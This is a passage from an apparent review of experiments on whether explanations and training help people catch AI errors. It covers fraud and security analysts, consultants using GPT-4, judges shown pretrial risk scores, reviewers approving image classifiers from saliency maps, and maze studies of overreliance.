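Measuring revenue instead of accuracy cannot explain why the benefit of attributions disappeared, since it disappeared on accuracy too. The new measure did shrink the benefit of the score, from 5.6 points of accuracy to a statistically insignificant 0.6 points of revenue. The score had helped analysts reject fewer genuine payments but not catch more fraud, and rejecting a genuine payment costs less than missing fraud. The realistic fraud rate may well have made attributions less useful, but the researchers changed several things at once, and the original benefit may have been chance. The analysts had also seen hundreds of attributions in the first study and may have learned to ignore them.

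The reported rates imply that analysts told fraud from genuine payments with a d′ of about 1.16 when they saw the score alone and 0.93 to 1.12 when they saw attributions, so there is no sign that explanations helped them do this. This d′ measures how well analysts judged payments, not how well they judged the AI. There is no way to calculate a rate of overreliance from this study, because a middling risk score is not a verdict that someone can accept or reject.

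Attributions did make analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the condition in which the retailer would have lost the most revenue. With fake explanations, they were less confident and rated the information as poorer, so they could evidently tell sensible explanations from senseless ones. But this didn't help them judge the scores, because the researchers had attached the nonsense explanations in the placebo conditions to genuine scores. By contrast, when LIME showed a classifier relying on "Posting" to detect atheism, the odd explanation revealed a bad model.

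In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that attributions helped show where to look. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and a third checked them carefully against the data. The analysts wanted to know how accurate the explanations were on earlier payments and whether they matched their team's usual reasoning. They also pointed out that their real job includes regular feedback on cases they got wrong, which the experiment did not provide. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving analysts a training period and a performance review with each type of explanation before measuring anything. This would directly test whether those analysts can learn to use attributions, but a study would need more than three analysts to show whether the result holds for others.

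### Security analysts

Several newer studies concern cybersecurity analysts, who review automated alerts and dismiss the false ones. These studies mainly compare ways of presenting the AI's output, and some of their measures are more informative about oversight than others. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four styles of explanation and recorded how often analysts changed their first judgment after reading one. That count alone does not show whether an explanation helped, because it includes changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

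*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a chat interface with a dashboard for detecting attacks on drones. Like the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, it separately measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right and how often they keep their own answer when they are right.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) shows analysts evidence for and against each type of attack without making a recommendation, much like the system that gave clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. Analysts therefore can't simply accept the AI's answer, although one-sided or mistaken evidence can still mislead them.

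Measuring accuracy is harder in a live workplace. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed analysts in a security operations centre who used an AI assistant on real alerts. The assistant's reasoning influenced the analysts' conclusions, so their agreement with it was not independent evidence that it was right. The researchers suggest hiring other analysts to redo some cases. During the trial, the researchers also revised the assistant's instructions and replaced its underlying model, so anything the analysts had learned about its weaknesses may have become outdated.

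### Consultants given a short course on GPT-4

A field experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did train some participants, and it gave others the same AI without training. The researchers released it as a working paper in September 2023 and published it in a journal in March 2026 as Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The title refers to the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, which is hard to see because tasks on either side can look equally difficult to a person.

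The part of the experiment most relevant to oversight gave 373 consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The chief executive of a fictional clothing company wanted to know which of its three brands to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had up to an hour to write a recommendation. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The consultants' performance could affect their bonuses, so they had good reason to try hard.

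The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training session. Graders who did not know the right answer also rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, from 1 to 10.

| Group | Consultants | Correct | Average time | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
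| GPT-4 and training | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

If the consultants who were not misled by GPT-4 did as well as those who worked without it, the results imply that it misled about 16% of the untrained group and 29% of the trained group. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those who had used GPT-4 also wrote more persuasive recommendations than those who had not, which would have made the mistake harder for a manager to spot.

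The training lasted about 30 minutes, according to *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment. It covered good practice, demonstrated it on a sample task and let people try GPT-4 on a problem they had just solved themselves. For this group, it also covered the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem-solving, showed an example of its reasoning going wrong and warned against relying on it heavily. Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training still made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool.

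Some of the evidence fits the idea that training made people rely on GPT-4 more. Trained consultants finished almost five minutes sooner than untrained ones, a statistically significant difference that could be explained by less checking. In the other half of the experiment, a separate group of 385 consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4, and training slightly raised the quality of their work, from 5.68 to 5.86 out of 10. Training thus seems to have improved work on the task GPT-4 did well and worsened it on the task GPT-4 did badly, as would happen if trained consultants accepted its output more readily.

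But the case is far from proven. The 10.6-point gap between trained and untrained users on the business problem could be chance (p = 0.08), and it comes from a single problem. On the shoe task, trained consultants were no faster than untrained ones. The main outcomes were correctness, speed and quality, none of which measures trust. A person who has just learned to get a complete memo out of GPT-4 may hand over more of the work without trusting the model more. The harm from using GPT-4 at all is much better established than any additional harm from the training.

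The course taught people how to use GPT-4 but not how to read its explanations. Many participants told the researchers informally that they had found GPT-4's rationales very convincing. Candelon and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produced its rationale after making its recommendation, so the recommendation did not rest on the reasons given. A lesson in reading rationales could have explained this and had consultants check each reason against the interview notes. Most of the consultants who worked without AI found the right answer in the same material, so the trained group probably knew enough about business for such a check to be useful.

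## Judges shown risk scores with explanations

Judges weigh conflicting evidence for a living, so they might be well equipped to question an algorithm. In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial already see a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

An error in such a score is harder to recognise than a wrong diagnosis. If a defendant with an estimated 30% risk of disappearing does disappear, the estimate may still have been sound, since three in ten such defendants should. Courts also never learn what the defendants they jailed would have done if released. Judges therefore get little feedback about where a score fails, and this makes an explanation of the score more attractive.

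### What the explanation says

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, uses nine facts about a defendant, including age, the current charge and earlier failures to appear in court. Points for these facts determine two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A separate flag marks a high risk of arrest for violence. A table converts the results into a recommendation, from simple release to much stricter options such as home detention. Local officials choose the table, so a strict recommendation may reflect county policy as much as the defendant's risk.

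In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) added counterfactual explanations to these recommendations. Because there were only nine facts, the researchers could try every change to a single fact and list those that altered the recommendation. A judge might read that the recommendation would have been option B instead of C if the defendant had one earlier failure to appear instead of two.

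In principle, the list shows what a recommendation depends on. If a 22-year-old would have received a milder recommendation at 23, a judge who thinks one year makes no difference could adjust for it. If the recommendation depends on an old conviction, the judge could ask what the conviction was for.

### Eight judges think aloud

The researchers interviewed eight sitting judges, four in each of two US states, who had 16 years' experience on average and already used the PSA at work. Each judge talked through four or five hypothetical cases in about an hour. For each case, they saw the facts and the recommendation, chose release conditions, then saw the counterfactuals and could revise their choice.

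All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One thought the defendant's record now showed a single missed court date. When a list included an extra pending charge, judges wanted to know what the charge was. Lists with changes in both directions confused them, because nobody can have a longer and a shorter record at once. While the confusion lasted, the explanations changed decisions only because the judges misread them. In a real court, the same mistake could lead a judge to jail someone over a conviction that never happened.

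Once the interviewers had cleared this up, the judges ignored the explanations. The defendant had not changed, so they saw no reason to change the decision. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Lawyers often ask about conduct, such as whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, whereas these explanations used hypothetical changes to the defendant's history to show something about the software.

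The judges also had a simpler reason to ignore the explanations. Most said they relied mainly on the charge and the defendant's record, and people who give a score little weight have little use for an explanation of it. The judges may have understated the score's influence, however. One judge who claimed to rely mostly on the facts also described accepting the recommendation when the risk was very low or very high.

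The study included a modest test of training. The first four judges received a short tutorial and some comprehension questions. The other four also received a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them, and the researchers then asked them to explain this back. Nearly all did so well, but their decisions still did not change. They could say what a counterfactual was but did not see why it should matter to them. Similarly, many clinicians saw heat maps highlighting irrelevant bone and did not act on them.

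One judge did describe the kind of use the designers had hoped for. If changing a single fact moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would wonder what was wrong with the calculation and ask someone to explain it.

Training can also convey something its teachers did not intend. One judge believed that an earlier course on the PSA had asked judges to follow the tool's recommendations. A member of the research team who had attended that course remembered instructors telling judges that they kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it.

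Eight judges are too few to show how common a misunderstanding is, though they can reveal one that designers had not foreseen. Even if these judges were a random sample, finding that none of the eight changed a decision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 31% of all judges doing so. For the four who received the fuller lesson, the upper limit is 53%. Those four also came from a different state, so training was not the only difference between the groups. Because the defendants were hypothetical, there were no outcomes to check the decisions against. A longer course or a clearer display might have worked better.

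### Asking about the software instead of the defendant

Explanations of this sort had more effect when people had to judge the software. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed 160 online workers a model's predictions about whether defendants would reoffend and asked how fair each prediction was. Participants saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two described the whole model, giving either the weight of each feature or the reoffending rates of different groups. The other two explained the individual prediction, citing either similar past defendants or a counterfactual.

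In some cases, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and the gap was wider with the two case-specific explanations. This is some evidence that an explanation can help people tell flawed outputs from sound ones. But the counterfactual explanation was a direct statement of the flaw, and it lowered ratings mainly among people who already objected to using race. A third of participants considered using race fair or were neutral. The groups averaged only 20 people, and no group judged predictions without an explanation.

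The experiment also shows that a lesson on counterfactuals would need to teach overseers not to assume race played no part in a prediction just because the counterfactual leaves it out. All 23 cases in which race reversed the prediction lay very close to the model's cut-off. The model gave race the same weight for everyone, but further from the cut-off that weight was too small to change the result, so a counterfactual would not include it.

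### Whether explanations improve predictions

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether risk scores improve people's decisions, which fairness ratings do not measure. In the study, 554 online workers estimated the risk posed by 25 real defendants. Courts had released all these defendants, so the outcomes were known. Each estimate earned 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. Participants averaged 0.756 without a risk score and 0.786 with one. The risk score alone achieved 0.807, so participants would have done better by copying it.

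They also raised the estimate above the score more often for Black defendants (30%) than for white defendants (22%). Much of this difference seems to come from prior arrests and convictions, which the score had already taken into account. An explanation that lists those factors might stop people counting them twice.

Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* tested such explanations and other ways of presenting the score on 1,156 new participants.

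| Basis of the estimate | Average result |
|---|---|
| Defendant's details only | 0.750 |
| Details and risk score | 0.774 |
| Details, then risk score after a first answer | 0.782 |
| Details and risk score, with the real outcome shown after each answer | 0.751 |
| Risk score alone | 0.803 |
| An answer of 30% for every defendant | 0.781 |

People achieved 0.774 with the risk score alone, and adding a list of the features that raised or lowered the score made no significant difference. The last row is calculated from the share of defendants in the sample who violated their release terms (32.3%). Giving every defendant the same estimate would have matched the best group of participants. The score itself was only slightly better, and explaining such a weak predictor can add little to accuracy.

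Green and Chen regarded showing participants the real outcomes as a form of training, but doing so eliminated the benefit of the risk score. After seeing that each defendant either did or did not violate the terms, many participants switched to extreme estimates. For a defendant with a true risk of 30%, an estimate of 0% earns 0.70 on average, less than the 0.79 for an estimate of 30%. By contrast, people who answered before seeing each score improved even in their first answers, apparently because they learned from the scores what a sensible estimate looked like. This is useful practice at prediction, but it does not help people catch the score's mistakes.

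Green and Chen also report that participants did not rely more on the score when it was more accurate. For pretrial decisions, the group with explanations even relied on it less in those cases, though in a similar task about loans they relied on it more. The test was demanding because most participants never learned any outcomes, and to pass they would have had to foresee results that the score had missed. A score with a deliberate flaw, visible in its explanation, would test oversight more directly.

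Yacoby and colleagues suggested that judges might find counterfactuals more natural if they could ask their own what-if questions. Liu, Lai and Tan had already tried this with lay people in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021). Some participants could change a defendant's age or record and see how the prediction changed, while others saw fixed highlights. The experiment used two sets of defendants, with 216 people in each of six conditions per set.

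Some participants saw explanations only in a practice phase, which included six cases and quiz questions about which features mattered. They then judged 20 new defendants without AI help. Another group never saw the AI, which provides the untrained comparison that most studies lack. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the six conditions in either set. In one set, people working alone were right about 61% of the time on defendants similar to those in the model's training data, compared with 68% for the AI, so they had room to learn from it. But the training was brief, since the whole task typically took about nine minutes.

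The interactive tool also did not reduce overreliance compared with fixed highlights. For familiar kinds of defendant, participants tended to agree with the AI at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right, which corresponds to a d′ of zero or below. They still found the interactive help more useful. In pilot interviews, some people rejected predictions because the explanation seemed counterintuitive, for instance when a violent charge lowered the predicted risk. But such a pattern can be real, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully.

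### Legal rationales that can be checked

More recent experiments give legal reviewers written reasons that cite documents. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court must check the creditor's paperwork. The assistant extracts quotations from the case file, confirms that they appear there, and then writes a recommendation that cites them. A reviewer can open the original page and see whether the quotation supports the conclusion.

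In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster at checking the average legal requirement. The benefits were largest where the task required a long search through documents. Everyone had received the same 80 minutes of training in the legal task, so these differences reflect the assistant rather than the training. The software marked any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied, which may have penalised slower reviewers. The overall gain in accuracy also does not show whether students noticed when the assistant was wrong.

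*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) varied training separately from access to an AI assistant. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive the assistant with training specific to it, the assistant with a general course on technology and law, or the general course alone. Judges with the specific training used the assistant four times as much as those who received it with the general course. They also used it more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to verify.

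Choosing tasks with checkable answers may be a valuable form of oversight because it reduces the need to spot subtle errors, but it is different from catching errors once they occur. Court districts with more of the specifically trained judges resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly, but appeals are an indirect measure of mistakes. Litigants do sometimes find errors that a judge missed. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who withdrew rulings after the parties pointed out invented quotations and allegations.

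### What the law assumes

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing if it came with a written warning. The warning had to mention that the company kept its method secret and that studies had raised questions about whether the score overstated the risk of minority offenders. The court expected judges to use discretion when applying the score to each individual.

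The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, which include some that help judges research and apply the law, to be designed so that overseers can interpret outputs correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4, which took effect in February 2025, required providers and users of AI to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as courts, and replacing Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy.

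The experiments cast doubt on the assumption that someone who interprets an output correctly will also catch its errors. The judges who received the fuller lesson could explain a counterfactual but still did not find it useful. Discretion may also worsen the problem the Loomis warning describes, since lay people without such a warning raised their estimates more often for Black defendants. None of the experiments tested a Loomis warning or a course designed to satisfy the Act, so they cannot show that such measures fail.

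Judges may need fewer reminders about automation bias than legislators suppose. Green and Chen cite Kentucky, which made risk assessments mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. The tool recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes a group of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that overseers could benefit from learning which facts outside the score are worth acting on.

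## People asked to approve or reject a model from its explanations

Before a court or hospital starts using a model, someone has to decide whether it is fit for use. A mistake at this stage affects every case the model later handles. Checking a sample of its outputs may not be enough, because a model can score well while relying on a shortcut. The classifier that detected atheism from the word "Posting" relied on a spurious correlation, meaning that the word went along with the right answer in the training data but had no real connection to it. An explanation exposed that shortcut, so explanations ought to be especially useful for deciding whether to approve a model.

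### Quality testers for a dog-breed classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. Over 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. After a short guide to ten dog breeds, they looked at pictures of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

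The researchers tested one sound model and four faulty set-ups.

| Set-up | Fault | Participants' verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | None | Mostly favourable | Mixed |
| Random labels | The training pictures had random breed names | Rejected | Wrong predictions |
| Reset layer | The network's last layer had random values | Rejected | Wrong predictions |
| Unfamiliar breeds | The test pictures showed breeds the model had never learned | Rejected | Wrong predictions |
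| Background shortcut | Each breed always appeared against the same background | Unsure, leaning towards rejection | Maps highlighted unexpected areas |

Participants caught the three faults that produced visibly wrong labels, and hardly needed the maps to do so. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about. However, people who cannot name the breed may also have trouble judging whether a map highlights the right part of the dog.

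The background shortcut was the best test of the maps because the model's predictions were presumably mostly right. The researchers had placed beagles in canyons and pugs on highways, and they tested the model on similar pictures. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model.

How well participants judged the models depended on the type of map. The simplest type, Gradient, shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this sensitivity over many noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds it up as the picture fades in from black. With Gradient maps, participants gave the sound model an average rating of 3.9 and the model with the shortcut 2.4. With SmoothGrad, the ratings were 3.8 and 2.0. With Integrated Gradients, they were 2.8 and 3.1, so participants rated the model with the shortcut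 slightly higher.

Two of the three types of map seem to have helped people tell a good model from a bad one. But no group saw the predictions without maps, and a pug on a highway might have made people suspicious even without one. Participants did not rate the same faulty model lower when they saw Integrated Gradients maps, which is some evidence against that explanation.

Some maps contain too little information about a fault for anyone to find it, so better training in reading maps would not help. In a separate test without participants, the researchers compared maps from two networks, one trained with a picture correctly labelled and the other with the same picture mislabelled. The two maps looked much alike, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Some other methods produced almost the same map even after the researchers replaced the network's upper layers with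 random values.

### Suspected and unsuspected faults

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations reveal faults that the reviewer has no reason to suspect. One of their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays. They had added a hospital tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty, and the network learned to associate the tag with that age group.

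A reviewer who suspects the tag can test for it by choosing a tagged X-ray that the network has assigned to that group and checking whether the map highlights the tag. A reviewer who doesn't suspect it has to come across a tagged image by luck. Suppose 2% of the available X-rays have the tag. Someone who inspects maps for 20 randomly chosen X-rays has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a tagged image (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), and must then realise what the highlighting means.

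Two other kinds of explanation have the same weakness. TCAV measures how strongly the model's score for a given answer responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag" or "floppy ears". The reviewer must think of the right concept and supply example pictures of it, because scores for other concepts don't reveal the problem. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It exposes the shortcut only if the reviewer uses it on a tagged X-ray and notices that the listed images are tagged too.

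This helps explain why early demonstrations of explanations looked promising. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Because snow generally appeared in the wolf pictures, a reviewer could find it without knowing where to look.

Even a direct test can give the wrong answer. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely saliency maps of tagged pictures matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For dog pictures, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 when the network relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 when it did not, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence of a fault. The maps separated the two kinds of network better on hand X-rays (0.65 to 0.81 against 0.46 to 0.61). When the shortcut was a blurred background, maps from the faulty networks scored only 0.13 to 0.35, so they largely missed a known fault.

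### The effect of a warning

In another experiment in the 2022 study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers randomly chose who was warned that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The table gives their median ratings on the same five-point scale.

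| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning or an explanation, participants rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one. SmoothGrad maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating to 3 but left the sound model's at 4, so they helped participants tell the two apart. However, a 3 is neutral and would not necessarily keep a faulty model off the market. Influential training images lowered both ratings to 3, so they seem to have made participants more suspicious of both models.

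Only people who had both the warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that concept scores can work when the reviewer knows about the fault. But the warning also lowered the sound model's rating by a point, so the gap between the two models' ratings stayed the same. The warning did not widen the gap with either of the other explanations. Among people who saw no explanation, it lowered only the sound model's rating.

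The warning therefore seems to have made participants stricter without making them better at telling good models from bad ones. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, though, and could miss a modest improvement. The warning also didn't teach participants how to investigate a model, for example by collecting pictures with and without a suspicious feature and comparing the model's results on them.

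### Whether machine-learning knowledge is enough

Neither experiment's reported results show whether participants with machine-learning experience did better than the others. Studies of people who build models for a living give a clearer idea of how much such experience helps.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists and other machine-learning staff at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000. The researchers gave each participant a printed tutorial and one of two tools, either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a chart of the curves shows how the model works.

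The exercise contained six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For instance, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset, which produced a strange spike on the charts. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available.

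In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable but no less willing to deploy it. Only 18% of all participants gave it a low rating for deployment. Although everyone had access to a tutorial, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a chart for an individual prediction represented. The survey had no group without a tutorial, so it cannot show whether the tutorial helped.

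In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) also found that more experienced people interpreted SHAP explanations better. But every participant in the survey judged a model trained on the doctored data, so reluctance to deploy was always the right response. More experienced people may have been better at spotting bad models or stricter about all models. Testing a sound model as well would have helped to show which.

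*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later compared these tools with having no tool. The 119 machine-learning practitioners in the experiment received similar census data and five multiple-choice questions about the data and a model. One group had an ordinary coding notebook and had to find or write code for any charts they wanted. The others had ready-made charts from a GAM or SHAP, or an interactive dashboard from Microsoft or Google.

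| Tool | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook only | 59% | 20 minutes |
| GAM charts | 44% | 4 minutes |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 5 minutes |
| Microsoft dashboard | 41% | 3 minutes |
| Google dashboard | 42% | 5 minutes |

Two of the five options counted as correct for each question, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The practitioners with tools scored barely higher. Kaur and colleagues think that a ready-made chart leads people to settle for the first answer that looks good enough. People with only the notebook wrote their own code and read the documentation far more often. In an exploratory analysis, previous experience with machine learning or such tools did not prevent the problem.

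The design may exaggerate the harm, because each question included a wrong answer that seemed obvious from the charts. The notebook group could also open hints containing some of the missing charts, and opened about twice as many hints as the groups with static charts. But the dashboard groups opened at least as many hints as the notebook group and still did worse, so hints alone cannot explain the difference.

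### Predicting and comparing models

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict where it will fail. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether 64 people with technical backgrounds, though not necessarily in machine learning, could do this. For each new picture, participants studied 12 similar examples and the network's results on them, then predicted whether the network would recognise the cat or horse. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples.

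The maps raised participants' accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7%, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The network was right on only six of the 14 new pictures, so anyone who predicted failure every time would have scored 57%. Participants had some idea of when the network would fail but greatly overestimated how often it would be right. Across both groups, they expected success on 79% of the pictures it got right and about 58% of those it got wrong (d′ of about 0.6).

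The maps also changed what participants noticed. When participants were asked what the network was sensitive to, things a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, made up 84% of the features mentioned by people who saw maps, compared with 55% for people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colours. Maps might therefore draw a reviewer's attention away from a fault that involves lighting or blur.

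Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked 42 people with machine-learning experience to choose between two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One had been trained on correctly labelled pictures, and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains. Participants saw 32 examples of the networks' predictions, then said which network they would deploy and which was more likely to be right on a particular picture.

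People without explanations answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. With SmoothGrad maps, the score was 80.0% for people who saw them only while studying the examples and 48.9% for people who also saw them during the test. With Grad-CAM maps, the scores were 68.6% and 66.7%, respectively. None of these scores differed statistically significantly from that of the group without explanations. Each group had only five to seven people, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial benefit or harm.

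A second task suggests that maps can distract people from simple patterns. Participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer. If the network had found no bus or train in the original picture, blurring generally made no difference. Five of the six people without explanations mentioned this pattern when they described the network, compared with three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps.

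Im and colleagues also made artificial "oracle" maps for choosing between the networks. The difference between the two networks' maps always showed which network was right, so anyone who knew the rule could have answered every question about an individual picture correctly. But participants had to work out the rule themselves, and those who saw oracle maps throughout scored only 75.6%. A short lesson could have taught them the rule, but real saliency maps follow no rule that reliably identifies the better model.

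## Maze experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that people often ignore explanations because checking them takes too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they tested this with mazes, where a line drawn along the AI's proposed route can make a wrong answer obvious. In two earlier experiments with more ordinary tasks, people had seemed to ignore the explanations.

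### Explanations that left overreliance in place

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the logic question.

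Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any task. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. Few participants used the explanations to check the AI. About 5% of sampled comments from those who saw explanations described doing so, and only 2% did on the logic questions.

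Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. With ordinary explanations, participants followed these wrong suggestions 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. For the same meals, people working without AI picked it 49% of the time, so many participants presumably knew enough to catch the mistake. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment does not show whether explanations increased overreliance.

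Other participants used versions designed to make them think before they saw the advice. The AI gave its suggestion only on request, after the participant had made a first choice, or after a 30-second wait. Across these versions, overreliance fell to 48%, and participants picked the right ingredient 27% of the time when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed (57% against 56%), which implies they did somewhat worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. The delays seem to have made people slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad, but also more likely to reject good ones. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which such prompts at the moment of decision worked better than teaching clinicians about common reasoning errors.

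### Five experiments with mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The suggestion was correct 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. The explanations showed the route to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 340 online workers small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50) mazes. Half saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the route highlighted on the maze. In the second, they gave 170 more people the route as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). In the fourth, they offered 114 people a bonus of 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

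The paper's effect sizes appear to be in log-odds. On this scale, a change of −1.74 divides the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 5.7. The last column below illustrates each estimate with the overreliance rate it would produce if the rate were otherwise 50%. These rates were not measured.

| Change | Mazes | Effect on overreliance (95% interval) | From 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted route | Small | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) | 46% |
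| Adding a highlighted route | Medium | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) | 29% |
| Adding a highlighted route | Large | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) | 15% |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Medium | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) | 16% |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Large | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) | 16% |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Large | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) | 28% |
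| Adding a highlighted route, with bonuses | Large | −2.47 (−3.36 to −1.72) | 8% |

On large mazes, highlighting the route clearly reduced overreliance, and it did so again in the fourth experiment with new participants. Written directions were no better than no explanation at any maze size. They contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. Raising the bonus fiftyfold also reduced overreliance, though apparently by less than highlighting the route.

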